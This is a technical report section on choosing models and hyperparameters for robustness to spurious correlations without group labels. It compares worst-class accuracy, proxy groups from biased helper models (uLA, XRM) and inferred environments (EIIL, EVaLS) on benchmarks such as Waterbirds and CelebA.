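The small loss on Waterbirds depends on the balanced official validation set. A random split of the training images would have about 5% conflicting examples in each class, as in the second example above, where the class criteria pick model A. Ye and colleagues' result also depends on the balanced set. They retrained the last layer of a network on half of it, selected by worst-class accuracy on the other half, and reached a worst-group accuracy of about 92%. When they retrained on only a tenth of the validation set, worst-group accuracy fell to 83.0%. The balanced images therefore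 helped with training as well as selection.

If the spurious rule in CelebA is that women are blond and men are not, the conflicting examples are concentrated in the non-blond class, half of which is women. But ERM classifies most of these women correctly. The group it gets wrong, blond men, is only 6% of the blond class, so in blond-class accuracy, a 33-point gain on blond men would offset a loss of only about 2 points on blond women.

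Worst-class accuracy still did far better than average accuracy on CelebA, probably because only 15% of the validation images show blond people. Selecting by average accuracy then favors networks that rarely predict "blond". A network that predicts it more often gets more blond people right, both women and men. Yang and colleagues found that sampling both classes equally often during training, without using gender, raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1%, which supports this explanation.

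Of the three datasets, CXRMultisite, which tests pneumonia detection, is the closest to the unknown-bias problem. About 90% of its pneumonia images come from one collection and about 90% of its healthy images from the other. Yang and colleagues split the data at random, so the validation set has the same bias as the training set. Selecting by worst-class accuracy was only 1.3 points better than selecting by average accuracy, and all 14 criteria lost at least 6.2 points. The dataset is semi-synthetic and results varied widely between models, but this is what the calculation predicts when both classes have the same share of bias-conflicting images.

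None of the three datasets matches the favourable example, in which the conflicting examples are concentrated in the class that the biased model gets wrong. A developer who doesn't know the bias can't check whether a new dataset matches it.

### Choosing hyperparameters as well as checkpoints

The losses above come from choosing a checkpoint within a run. Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to choose hyperparameters. They report that doing so without validation group labels lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on average, but the loss varied widely. For four methods, the next table compares their worst-group accuracies under worst-class selection with those of models selected on the test set using group labels. None of the four methods uses group labels in training, so the differences come mainly from selection.

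| Method | CelebA: test-set selection | CelebA: worst-class selection | CivilComments: test-set selection | CivilComments: worst-class selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 57.6% | 63.7% | 63.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 64.1% | 60.2% | 68.7% | 62.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 53.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 42.2% |
| JTT | 70.0% | 48.3% | 64.3% | 51.0% |

JTT lost almost 22 points on CelebA and finished below ERM. Its 70.0% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10 points over three seeds, and selecting on the test set inflates every method's score. Even so, a developer using worst-class accuracy would have done better with ERM than with JTT on both datasets.

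Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, report much smaller losses with a related criterion, the average difference in accuracy between pairs of classes:

$$\text{ClassDiff}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\text{Acc}_i-\text{Acc}_j\right|$$

The paper that introduced BAM kept the checkpoint with the smallest difference in accuracy between classes. For JTT, using this criterion instead of worst-group validation accuracy changed worst-group test accuracy from 86.8% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 78.7% to 75.4% on CelebA. For BAM, it changed from 89.2% to 89.1% and from 83.5% to 80.1%. But general settings such as the learning rate came from earlier work on JTT, which had tuned them with group labels, so the criterion was used to choose fewer settings than in Yang and colleagues' search.

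Li and colleagues proved that if the accuracies of any two groups differ by at most $\varepsilon$, ClassDiff is also at most $\varepsilon$. But a small ClassDiff doesn't guarantee that the groups have similar accuracies. When 5% of each class is conflicting, model A has a ClassDiff of zero despite a gap of 89 points between aligned and conflicting examples. A network that guesses at random also has a ClassDiff near zero. This may be why the criterion lost 27.2 points on NICO++ in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, where worst-class accuracy lost 5.3. NICO++ has 60 classes, while Li and colleagues' datasets had two or three. Worst-class accuracy is the safer choice because a network that is equally bad at every class scores poorly on it.

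### Why worst-case scores are noisy

If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the validation set contains $n$ examples of that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The random split of Waterbirds considered earlier would contain 278 waterbirds, about 14 of them on land. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 10.7 points for waterbirds on land and 2.4 points for the whole waterbird class. Worst-class accuracy is therefore much less noisy than worst-group accuracy, but it is also less sensitive to the rare group.

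Taking a minimum adds to the problem. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate on every group, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of four measured accuracies will then average about 75%, and the lowest of 16 about 71%. The group with the lowest measured accuracy can change by chance from one checkpoint to the next, so the criterion may select a checkpoint because of favorable errors.

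*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a validation set with only two examples of a minority group, and warns that an extensive hyperparameter search may select a model that got both right by chance. A model with a true accuracy of 30% on that group would get both right 9% of the time. With 20 such models, the chance that at least one does so rises to about 85%, if their results are independent.

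One remedy is to average several of the lowest scores. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, used style transfer to combine 20 subject classes with 20 visual styles in each of 12 datasets, which gives 400 groups per dataset. They propose tuning by the accuracy on the $M$ worst groups:

$$\text{Top-}M=\frac{\text{Acc}_{(1)}+\text{Acc}_{(2)}+\cdots+\text{Acc}_{(M)}}{M}$$

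where $\text{Acc}_{(1)}$ is the lowest group accuracy, $\text{Acc}_{(2)}$ the second lowest, and so on. With $M=3$ and group accuracies of 40%, 55%, 58% and 90%, the score is 51%. An error of 9 points in the lowest accuracy then moves the score by only 3 points, provided that the same three groups stay at the bottom. Mussard and colleagues found that tuning by this measure gave better final worst-group accuracy than tuning by the single worst group when there were many groups.

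They had group labels, but a developer without them could average the accuracies of the $M$ worst classes in the same way. This adds an option only when there are three or more classes, because with two, $M=1$ is worst-class accuracy and $M=2$ is class-balanced accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues studied a related criterion that splits each class further, and found that taking the minimum suits tasks with few classes.

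In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) tested how the amount of data affects the choice of criterion. They simulated a one-dimensional regression problem with overlapping intervals as the groups, designed so that the settings with the lowest overall loss did not have the lowest worst-group loss. They tuned several algorithms by each measure and repeated the experiment 20 times. With 26,000 training points per run, tuning by worst-group loss improved worst-group performance. With 260, it was unreliable, and one algorithm had a higher worst-group loss than when tuned by overall loss.

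Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend tuning by overall loss when data are limited. However, they also used known groups and did not study a biased validation set, on which overall loss tends to favour the biased model. Their results are a reason to distrust small differences in a worst-case score, but not to return to average accuracy when the bias is unknown.

Repeating runs can remove another source of noise. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, first shortlists settings by mean worst-group accuracy over several random seeds, then picks the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation. It would therefore pick a setting that averages 77% with a standard deviation of 2 points over one that averages 80% with a standard deviation of 8. A developer could apply the same rule to worst-class accuracy, which doesn't require group labels. But the rule only penalises variation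 between seeds. The scores can be similar across seeds and still be wrong if every seed is scored on the same few unrepresentative validation examples.

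## Validating against a deliberately biased model

Class accuracies can't reveal the bias if conflicting examples make up the same small share of every class. The developer then has to divide each class further. One way is to train a helper model to rely on the bias, run it on the validation set, and separate the examples it misclassifies from those it gets right. Conflicting examples should be much more common among the mistakes. The developer then ranks candidate models using these proxy groups in place of the real groups.

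### How pure the proxy groups must be

Let $r$ be the share of conflicting examples in the validation set. Suppose the helper misclassifies a share $\beta$ of the conflicting examples and a share $\alpha$ of the aligned ones. The share $s$ of conflicting examples among its mistakes then follows from

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is 5% and the helper gets 80% of conflicting and 2% of aligned examples wrong, about 68% of its mistakes are on conflicting examples. Garg and colleagues derived a special case in which the helper follows the bias on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each kind of example. With $r$ still at 5%, conflicting examples account for 72% of the mistakes when $\varepsilon=2\%$, but only 32% when $\varepsilon=10\%$.

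The helper's mistakes can be useful for validation even if they include some aligned examples. In the earlier example, model B outscores the more biased model A on any group with more than about 8.5% conflicting examples. When 5% of the validation set is conflicting, the helper's mistakes exceed that share if its error rate is about 1.8 times as high on conflicting examples as on aligned ones. When only 0.5% is conflicting, its error rate must be about 19 times as high.

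### A helper stopped after one epoch

Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang (2021), in *Boosting Worst-Group Accuracy Without Group Annotations*, proposed an early version of this method. Their poster, *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, gives the procedure:

1. Train a helper for one epoch, choosing its other hyperparameters by average validation accuracy.
2. Mark every training and validation example that the helper misclassifies as belonging to a minority group.
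3. Train candidate models that give the marked training examples more weight, or that use GroupDRO on the marked groups.
4. Choose the candidates' hyperparameters and stopping time by worst-group accuracy on the marked validation set.

The first step takes advantage of the tendency of average accuracy to favour biased models.

A single helper also makes mistakes by chance, so Bardenhagen and colleagues trained $K$ of them and averaged the results:

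$$C(f)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{WGA}(f;V_i)$$

Here $V_i$ is the validation set as marked by helper $i$, and WGA is the worst-group accuracy of candidate $f$ on it. An example that every helper misclassifies affects the score more than one that only a single helper misclassifies. Using several helpers made the choice of stopping time more reliable. In a comparison where JTT had access to group labels, the labels could help it find more of the minority examples, but the share of correct marks stayed similar.

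In the comparison by Tsirigotis and colleagues, the procedure reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.5% on Waterbirds and 78.9% on CelebA. JTT tuned with group labels did 8.2 points better on Waterbirds but only 2.2 points better on CelebA. The fixed single epoch may be one reason for the difference, because it suited JTT's helper on CelebA but not on Waterbirds.

### A linear helper on self-supervised features

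Tsirigotis and colleagues limit what the helper can learn by keeping it small. Their method, uLA (unsupervised logit adjustment), begins with self-supervised pretraining, which trains a network on images without their class labels. They used MoCoV2+, an algorithm that makes randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to produce similar internal features for copies of the same image and different features for other images.

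They then freeze the network and train a linear classifier, the helper, on its features to predict the class. The helper can only compute a weighted sum of these features, so it has little capacity to memorise exceptions and relies on whatever is easiest to read from them.

In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the corruption was easier to predict from the self-supervised features than the object was. Tsirigotis and colleagues trained one linear classifier on those features to identify the object and another to identify the corruption, with 1% of the training images bias-conflicting. On unbiased test images, the object classifier was right 36.5% of the time and the corruption classifier 82.1%.

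### The criterion, worked by hand

uLA groups the validation examples by true label $y$ and helper prediction $b$. With $K$ classes there are $K^2$ such pairs, and the selection criterion is the candidate's mean accuracy over them:

$$\text{BalAcc}(f)=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K}\text{Acc}_{y,b}(f)$$

The table applies it to models A and B, using an invented validation set of 800 landbirds and 200 waterbirds in which 5% of the images in each class are conflicting. The helper misclassifies 80% of the conflicting images and a few of the aligned ones. As before, A gets 99% of aligned and 10% of conflicting images right, and B gets 92% and 85%.

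| True class | Helper's prediction | Aligned images | Conflicting images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Landbird | 752 | 8 | 98.1% | 91.9% |
| Landbird | Waterbird | 8 | 32 | 27.8% | 86.4% |
| Waterbird | Waterbird | 178 | 2 | 98.0% | 91.9% |
| Waterbird | Landbird | 12 | 8 | 63.4% | 89.2% |
| Mean of the four groups | | | | 71.8% | 89.9% |
| Average over all images | | 950 | 50 | 94.55% | 91.65% |

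A has the higher average accuracy, but B scores 18 points higher on the proxy criterion. B is also almost 26 points more accurate on the fourth group, even though that group contains more aligned than conflicting images. Tsirigotis and colleagues used the lowest of the four group accuracies as their criterion on Waterbirds and CelebA, and it also selects B here, by 86.4% to 27.8%.

They used the mean for tasks with more classes. Ten classes give 100 groups, 90 of which contain the images that the helper misclassified. If 1% of 5,000 validation images were conflicting, about 50 conflicting images would be spread over those 90 groups, so a minimum would often depend on one image.

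### How uLA trains and searches

The helper is also used to correct the training of the final network. For each class $y$, uLA adds $\eta\ln\hat p(y\mid b)$ to the network's output score, where $\hat p(y\mid b)$ is the estimated share of class $y$ among training examples for which the helper predicts $b$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. In a training set with the same proportions as the table, the helper calls 780 images landbirds, of which 760 are landbirds and 20 are waterbirds. For a waterbird on land, the correction at $\eta=1$ puts "waterbird" $\ln(760/20)\approx 3.6$ points behind "landbird", so the network's output must depend on strong evidence from the bird itself to overcome it. The developer removes the correction after training.

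The final network starts from the pretrained one. uLA computes the proxy criterion after every epoch, keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint from each run, and ranks the runs by the same score. Tsirigotis and colleagues tried 64 random combinations of settings per dataset, or 128 on Waterbirds. The settings included the learning rate, weight decay, $\eta$, a temperature that adjusts the helper's confidence, and how long the helper trained. Where they pretrained the network themselves, they also varied its pretraining time.

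### When the helper fits everything

To test the value of self-supervised pretraining, Tsirigotis and colleagues ran two hyperparameter searches on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images. The helper was a linear classifier on self-supervised features in one search and a network trained entirely on class labels in the other. The correlation between each run's best criterion score and the selected model's accuracy on unbiased test images was 0.82 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.89) with self-supervised pretraining and 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) with supervised training. The intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

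Their explanation is that a network trained on class labels may fit the entire training set, and the criterion then reduces to accuracy on data with the same bias. If the helper has learned the intended feature well enough to err equally often on aligned and conflicting examples, then $\beta=\alpha$ and the purity formula gives $s=r$. Every proxy group in the example then contains 5% conflicting images, so the criterion selects A, as average accuracy does. If the helper makes no mistakes on the validation set, the only groups left are those of correct predictions, which are the classes themselves.

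A helper that fits the training set by memorising its exceptions may still misclassify new conflicting examples, in which case the validation groups remain useful. But its predictions match the label of every training example, so uLA's correction already provides the right answer and leaves the final network little to learn.

The search can make a collapse harder to notice. Because uLA varies the helper's training time, it can compare candidates on different groups. Model A would score 94.55% with a collapsed helper, more than B's 89.9% with a good one, so the search would keep A and the useless helper. This probably did not happen on Waterbirds or CelebA, where the search selected the shortest helper training available (50 steps and 10 epochs). A developer can avoid this by fixing the helper before comparing candidates, as Bardenhagen and colleagues did.

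### Results for uLA

The table gives worst-group accuracy. The JTT figures come from Liu and colleagues, and the rest from the comparison by Tsirigotis and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bardenhagen and colleagues | None | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| uLA | None | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |

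The CelebA result is the stronger evidence for validation by proxy groups. On CelebA, uLA came within 2.4 points of GroupDRO, although its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over five seeds. On Waterbirds, model selection benefited from the balanced official validation set. Tsirigotis and colleagues also used a network that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, instead of doing their own self-supervised pretraining on Waterbirds.

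On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images, where the validation set shares the bias, uLA reached 62.5% accuracy on unbiased test images, compared with 25.8% for ERM and 38.3% for GroupDRO. Pretraining with Barlow Twins instead of MoCoV2+ lowered uLA's accuracy to 50.1%. These results combine the effects of pretraining, the training correction and model selection, so they don't show how much the selection criterion contributed.

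### XRM: two helpers that copy each other's mistakes

XRM (cross-risk minimisation), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, keeps the helper biased by changing the training labels. It works as follows:

1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks, the twins. Each twin trains on its own half and holds out the other.
2. At each training step, let each twin predict the labels of the examples it holds out.
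3. Replace an example's label with the held-out prediction, with a probability that rises with the twin's confidence, and continue training on the new labels.
4. Repeat with different hyperparameters and keep the pair of twins that ended with the most changed labels.
5. Put an example in the "mistake" group of its class if either twin misclassifies it according to its original label. Put it in the other group if both are right.

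With $n$ classes, and $p$ as the probability the twin gives to its predicted class, the probability of a replacement in step 3 is

$$\left(p-\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n}{n-1}$$

For two classes this equals $2p-1$. If a twin gives a held-out waterbird on land a 95% chance of being a landbird, the label changes to "landbird" with 90% probability. At 60% confidence, the probability is 20%. An untrained twin gives both classes about 50%, so labels rarely change at the start.

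After the change, the other twin trains on that waterbird labelled as a landbird. It no longer has to memorise the image or learn the bird's shape to lower its loss, so it relies more on the background and makes similar mistakes for the first twin to copy. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels belonged to the two smallest groups, and their number levelled off during training. XRM therefore doesn't need to stop the twins at a particular epoch.

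Step 4 compares the final labels with the original ones, because a label can change more than once. Pezeshki and colleagues tried ten random hyperparameter combinations for the twins and excluded any pair that misclassified a whole class. In a separate test on Waterbirds, they varied the twins' learning rate and weight decay and trained GroupDRO on the groups from each pair. GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.3% with the pair that had the most changed labels, and many other settings did nearly as well.

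Counting changed labels rewards any confident mistake, whether or not the bias caused it. Pezeshki and colleagues note that CrossSplit, a method for training on wrongly labelled data, treats confident mistakes on held-out examples as signs of a wrong label. Wrongly labelled examples could therefore fill XRM's mistake groups along with examples that conflict with the bias.

XRM can apply the rule in step 5 to training examples as well as validation examples. Each twin trains on only half the training data, so every training example is unseen by at least one twin, and neither twin trains on the validation examples. In the image experiments with pretrained networks, Pezeshki and colleagues froze the network and trained only a linear layer for each twin, so these helpers had about as little capacity as uLA's.

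### XRM against class labels and human labels

Pezeshki and colleagues trained GroupDRO with three kinds of groups: the classes alone, human annotations and XRM's proxy groups. Each version used its own groups for both training and selection. They tried ten hyperparameter combinations, chose the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, and repeated the chosen run with ten seeds. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with groups defined by the human annotations. ImageNetBG tests object recognition when the background changes.

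| Dataset | Classes only | Human labels | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| ColorMNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Average | 61.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% |

XRM's 8-point average lead over human labels comes entirely from ColorMNIST. Without it, the averages are 79.5% for XRM, 80.1% for human labels and 70.3% for classes.

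The human annotations in ColorMNIST record which of two sources an image came from, so they are not group labels in this report's sense. Colour agrees with the class label in 80% of images from one source, 90% from the other and 10% of test images. The digit's shape agrees with the class label only 75% of the time. A model that uses colour therefore beats one that uses shape on both sources, and GroupDRO with these annotations learns colour and fails on the test set. XRM separated the images by whether colour agreed with the class label, and its accuracy of 69.7% is close to the 75% that a model using shape alone could reach. XRM greatly improved on the available annotations, but this result doesn't show that it beats correct group labels.

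XRM's groups did less well with simpler training methods. Excluding ColorMNIST, they trailed human labels by 1.9 points on average when the method gave examples from small groups more weight, and by 3.3 points when it discarded examples until all groups were the same size. The worst case was discarding on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy was 44.6% with XRM's groups, 71.1% with human labels and 65.4% with classes alone. Weighting with the same XRM groups gave 72.2%, so the groups were still of some use. Discarding is fragile because it leaves each group only as many examples as the smallest one has. On MultiNLI, it averaged 52.4% with human labels, with a standard deviation of 25.8 points, while XRM's groups gave 72.0%.

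Pezeshki and colleagues ran a control on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, to test whether any division of the data would be enough. They used a method that aligns features across subsets of the data and measured accuracy on the hardest of the four styles. Accuracy was 77.7% with subsets based on the human style labels, 77.3% with XRM's subsets and 71.6% with random subsets, compared with 72.6% for ERM.

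### What selection contributes on its own

GroupDRO uses the proxy groups in both training and model selection, so its results don't show how much of the gain comes from selection. ERM doesn't use groups in training, so in the ERM experiments of Pezeshki and colleagues, the groups affected only the choice of hyperparameters and stopping point. When selection used only class labels, the criterion was worst-class accuracy.

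| Dataset | ERM, selected by classes | ERM, selected by human labels | ERM, selected by XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 55.1% | 58.6% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 74.0% | 64.7% |
| ColorMNIST | 10.0% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| ImageNetBG | 78.4% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 60.8% | 60.1% |

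Selecting models by XRM's groups instead of worst-class accuracy raised the average by 1.8 points, and selecting by human labels raised it by 2.5. For GroupDRO, replacing classes with XRM's groups in both training and selection raised the average by 16.5 points. On Waterbirds, the gain was 20.8 points with GroupDRO and zero with ERM. Most of XRM's benefit therefore seems to come from training on its groups.

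The ERM results may understate the value of selection for other methods. All three criteria gave the same accuracy on Waterbirds, probably because none of the ten settings produced a much better ERM model. Debiasing methods produce a wider range of models, and in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, selection by classes lowered JTT's accuracy far more than ERM's. A more direct test, which Pezeshki and colleagues' tables don't include, would train GroupDRO on XRM's groups and compare selection by those groups with selection by classes.

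The individual differences are also uncertain. The choice among ten settings used one seed, and the ten later seeds repeated only the chosen setting, so the reported standard deviations exclude the variation from choosing that setting. On CivilComments, ERM selected by XRM's groups trailed ERM selected by classes by 2.5 points, but its standard deviation was 9.8 points.

A comparison with BAM also suggests that good selection doesn't require proxy groups. BAM, the method of Li and colleagues, selects models by differences in accuracy between classes. Over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, XRM with GroupDRO averaged 80.4% and BAM 79.8%. BAM was better on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and XRM was 9 points better on CelebA. Pezeshki and colleagues call JTT, at 58.9%, the second-best method without group labels, but BAM is well ahead of JTT in their own table. The BAM figures come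 from its original paper, so the search and training settings differed.

### When the easy feature is the right one

Helper methods assume that the feature a network learns first is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption with pairs of coloured-digit datasets that look the same once their sources are mixed. In one dataset, where shape was the reliable feature and colour the spurious one, XRM followed by GroupDRO had a test accuracy of 71%, against 37% for ERM. In its counterpart, where the roles were swapped, ERM did better, with 85% against 57% for XRM.

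The proxy criterion would mislead a developer in the second case. A helper that relies on colour is using the intended feature, so it makes mistakes on the images where that feature fails. Selecting for high scores on those images therefore favours candidates that use shape. The developer cannot tell from the mixed training data which dataset they have.

### Work since 2025

More recent papers have mostly developed other ways to form proxy groups. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) makes the helper more biased by removing class information from its input features, so that it has to classify by whatever remains. The paper proves that this makes the helper more susceptible to spurious features, and uses the resulting groups to correct the final model's training.

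Asaad and colleagues measured how the purity of a proxy minority group changes as the group grows. Their training set had 55,000 examples, 249 of them in the minority. They used a biased model's predictions to mark examples as minority. When they marked about 28, all of them were in the minority, but when they marked 1% of the set, or about 550, fewer than 40% were. A developer who validates on such groups must also trade purity against size, because a very pure group may be too small to give a stable score.

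A helper model that fits every training example leaves no mistakes from which to infer groups. Kumar instead measures how sensitive a fully trained network's predictions are to changes in the input. On Waterbirds, this method marked about twice as many examples as the true minority contains, but retraining with the inferred groups still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Kumar ran the experiment with a single seed and did not compare it with other ways of inferring groups under the same conditions.

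Garg and colleagues ran the closest recent test of proxy groups as a selection criterion, although they did not rerun uLA or XRM. They train a network for one to three epochs, then split each class into an "easy" branch for the training images the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. The network then continues training with a separate output for each branch. They group the validation images by predicted branch and use the lowest group accuracy to decide when to stop training and to tune hyperparameters. Each branch belongs to one class, so a group's accuracy is the share of its images that truly belong to that class. uLA instead starts from the true class when forming groups.

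They then compared this score with true worst-group test accuracy throughout training. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the checkpoints have the same order under both measures.

| Dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.71 |
| UMNIST (digits, with few eights) | 0.43 |

The UMNIST result follows from how the groups form. ERM already reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.9%, so the first stage classified many of the rare eights correctly and sent them to the easy branch. The weak criterion did little harm, and the selected models still had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7%.

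The CelebA results are the best evidence on the unknown-bias problem, because the validation sets for Waterbirds and Colored MNIST did not share the training bias. The selected models reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on CelebA, close to uLA's 86.5%. But the correlations compare checkpoints within a run, where both scores may rise simply because the network is improving, so they don't show that the criterion ranks different hyperparameter settings equally well. Garg and colleagues also don't list the length of the first stage, which determines how biased the groups are, among the settings they searched.

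## Validating against inferred environments and clusters

Developers can divide a validation set that has no group labels by using a helper model's mistakes, a finished model's scores, the features inside a network or the objects in the images. In each case, they measure each candidate model's accuracy on every part and rank the candidates by their lowest accuracy.

### How EIIL infers environments

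An environment is a subset of the data in which the spurious correlation is stronger or weaker than in other subsets. If 99% of the waterbirds in one subset are on water but only 60% in another, the two subsets are different environments. A classifier that relies on the background does worse on the second, while one that relies on the bird does about equally well on both. Unlike a group, an environment can contain both aligned and conflicting examples.

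*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduced EIIL, which infers two environments from the predictions of a reference model, usually one trained by ERM. It looks for a split in which the same prediction is reliable in one environment and unreliable in the other. For example, if the reference model relies on the background and gives a set of images a 95% chance of showing a waterbird, the ideal split puts the images that do show waterbirds in one environment and the rest in the other.

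The objective comes from invariant risk minimisation, a training method that needs known environments. Multiply the reference model's output scores $\Phi(x)$ by a number $w$, and ask how fast the loss in each environment changes as $w$ moves away from 1. A fast change means that the model is too confident or not confident enough in that environment. Let $q_i(e)$ be the probability that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$. EIIL keeps the model fixed and searches for the assignment that makes the changes as large as possible:

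$$\tilde R^{e}(w,q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad q^{*}=\arg\max_{q}\sum_{e}\left\|\nabla_{w}\tilde R^{e}(w,q)\right\|_{w=1}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $N$ the number of examples.

With two classes, let $m$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. Each example then contributes $-m/(1+e^{m})$ to the gradient. A confident correct prediction with $m=4$ contributes −0.07 and an equally confident mistake contributes +3.93, so they partly cancel in an environment that contains both. Suppose the model gets 95 aligned examples right and 5 conflicting ones wrong, all with this confidence. Leaving out the factor $1/N$, the gradient magnitudes of two environments with the same mix add up to 12.8. Putting the mistakes in one environment and the correct predictions in the other raises the sum to 26.5.

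Maximizing the two-class objective exactly therefore puts all the mistakes in one environment, much as a helper model would. In practice, the search can stop before reaching that maximum, because moving a confidently classified example barely changes the objective. EIIL's environments may then be more mixed than those from a split by mistakes.

Creager and colleagues proved that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the best split puts the examples in which that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. They used the inferred environments for training. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO with these environments reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for GroupDRO with human group labels. EIIL worked better on this dataset when the reference model had not finished training, so it also requires choosing when to stop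 training that model.

Creager and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on the reference model. In a two-class set of coloured digits, they flipped a share of the labels at random. With 25% flipped, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so ERM learned colour. EIIL then reached 68.4% accuracy on test images with the colour correlation reversed, against 13.8% for ERM. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape was the better predictor, so ERM learned shape and did well, while EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded colour classifier, EIIL worked at every level of label noise. They suggest choosing the reference model by worst-group validation accuracy if it is available, but it isn't when the bias is unknown.

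### EVaLS step by step

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, used inferred environments only for selection. Their method, EVaLS (environment-based validation and loss-based sampling), starts from a finished ERM network and retrains its last layer:

1. Divide the held-out data at random into a retraining part and a selection part.
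2. Run EIIL on the selection part, with the ERM network as the reference model, and divide both environments by class. Two classes give four subsets.
3. Compute the ERM network's loss on the retraining part. From each class, take the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest.
4. Retrain the last layer on these examples and leave the rest of the network unchanged.
5. Measure the new model's accuracy on each subset of the selection part.
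6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other settings and keep the model whose lowest accuracy is highest.

The criterion in the last step is worst-environment accuracy:

$$\text{WEA}(f)=\min_{e,\,y}\text{Acc}_{e,y}(f)$$

Here $\text{Acc}_{e,y}(f)$ is the accuracy of candidate $f$ on examples of class $y$ in environment $e$.

Step 3 is meant to produce a retraining set in which the groups are about equally common, since conflicting examples are concentrated among the high losses and aligned ones among the low losses. Ghaznavi and colleagues proved that exact balance is possible if each group's output scores follow a normal distribution and the minority's scores are at least as spread out as the majority's. They found this spread on Waterbirds and CelebA. But exact balance may require different numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples, whereas EVaLS takes $k$ of each. The result therefore depends on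 $k$, which has to be chosen using the selection criterion. On Waterbirds, they tried nine values of $k$ and 15 strengths of an $\ell_1$ penalty, which pushes parameters towards zero, for a total of 135 combinations.

### Inferred environments compared with group labels

Ghaznavi and colleagues also ran EVaLS with group labels in step 5 to isolate the effect of selection. They made a similar change to two other methods that retrain the last layer, DFR and automatic feature reweighting (AFR). AFR gives an example more weight the less probability the ERM network assigns to its correct label. UrbanCars contains pictures of urban and country cars, with a background and a second object that both usually match the type of car. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

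| Method | Dataset | Selected by inferred environments | Selected by group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVaLS | Waterbirds | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| EVaLS | CelebA | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| EVaLS | UrbanCars | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| DFR | Waterbirds | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| DFR | CelebA | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| AFR | Waterbirds | 82.6% | 90.4% |
| AFR | CelebA | 72.5% | 82.0% |

The two criteria worked about equally well for EVaLS, with each difference between them smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations over three runs. The choice of settings did matter, because the best and worst settings differed in worst-group validation accuracy by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars.

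CelebA is the most informative of the three datasets because its validation set shares the training bias. EIIL only weakly separated the groups there. Among blond people, the share of men differed by 14 percentage points between the two environments, so men made up at least 14% of the blond people in one environment, compared with 6% of the blond validation images overall. That still exceeds the 8.5% at which the choice between models A and B switches to the less biased one.

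The Waterbirds result depends on the balanced official validation set, which supplies both the retraining and the selection data. If a random split of the training images were divided equally between the two uses instead, each half would contain only about seven waterbirds on land, and for retraining this is fewer than the smallest $k$ in the search. On UrbanCars, the validation groups record only one of the two biases, so the last column does not represent selection with full knowledge of both.

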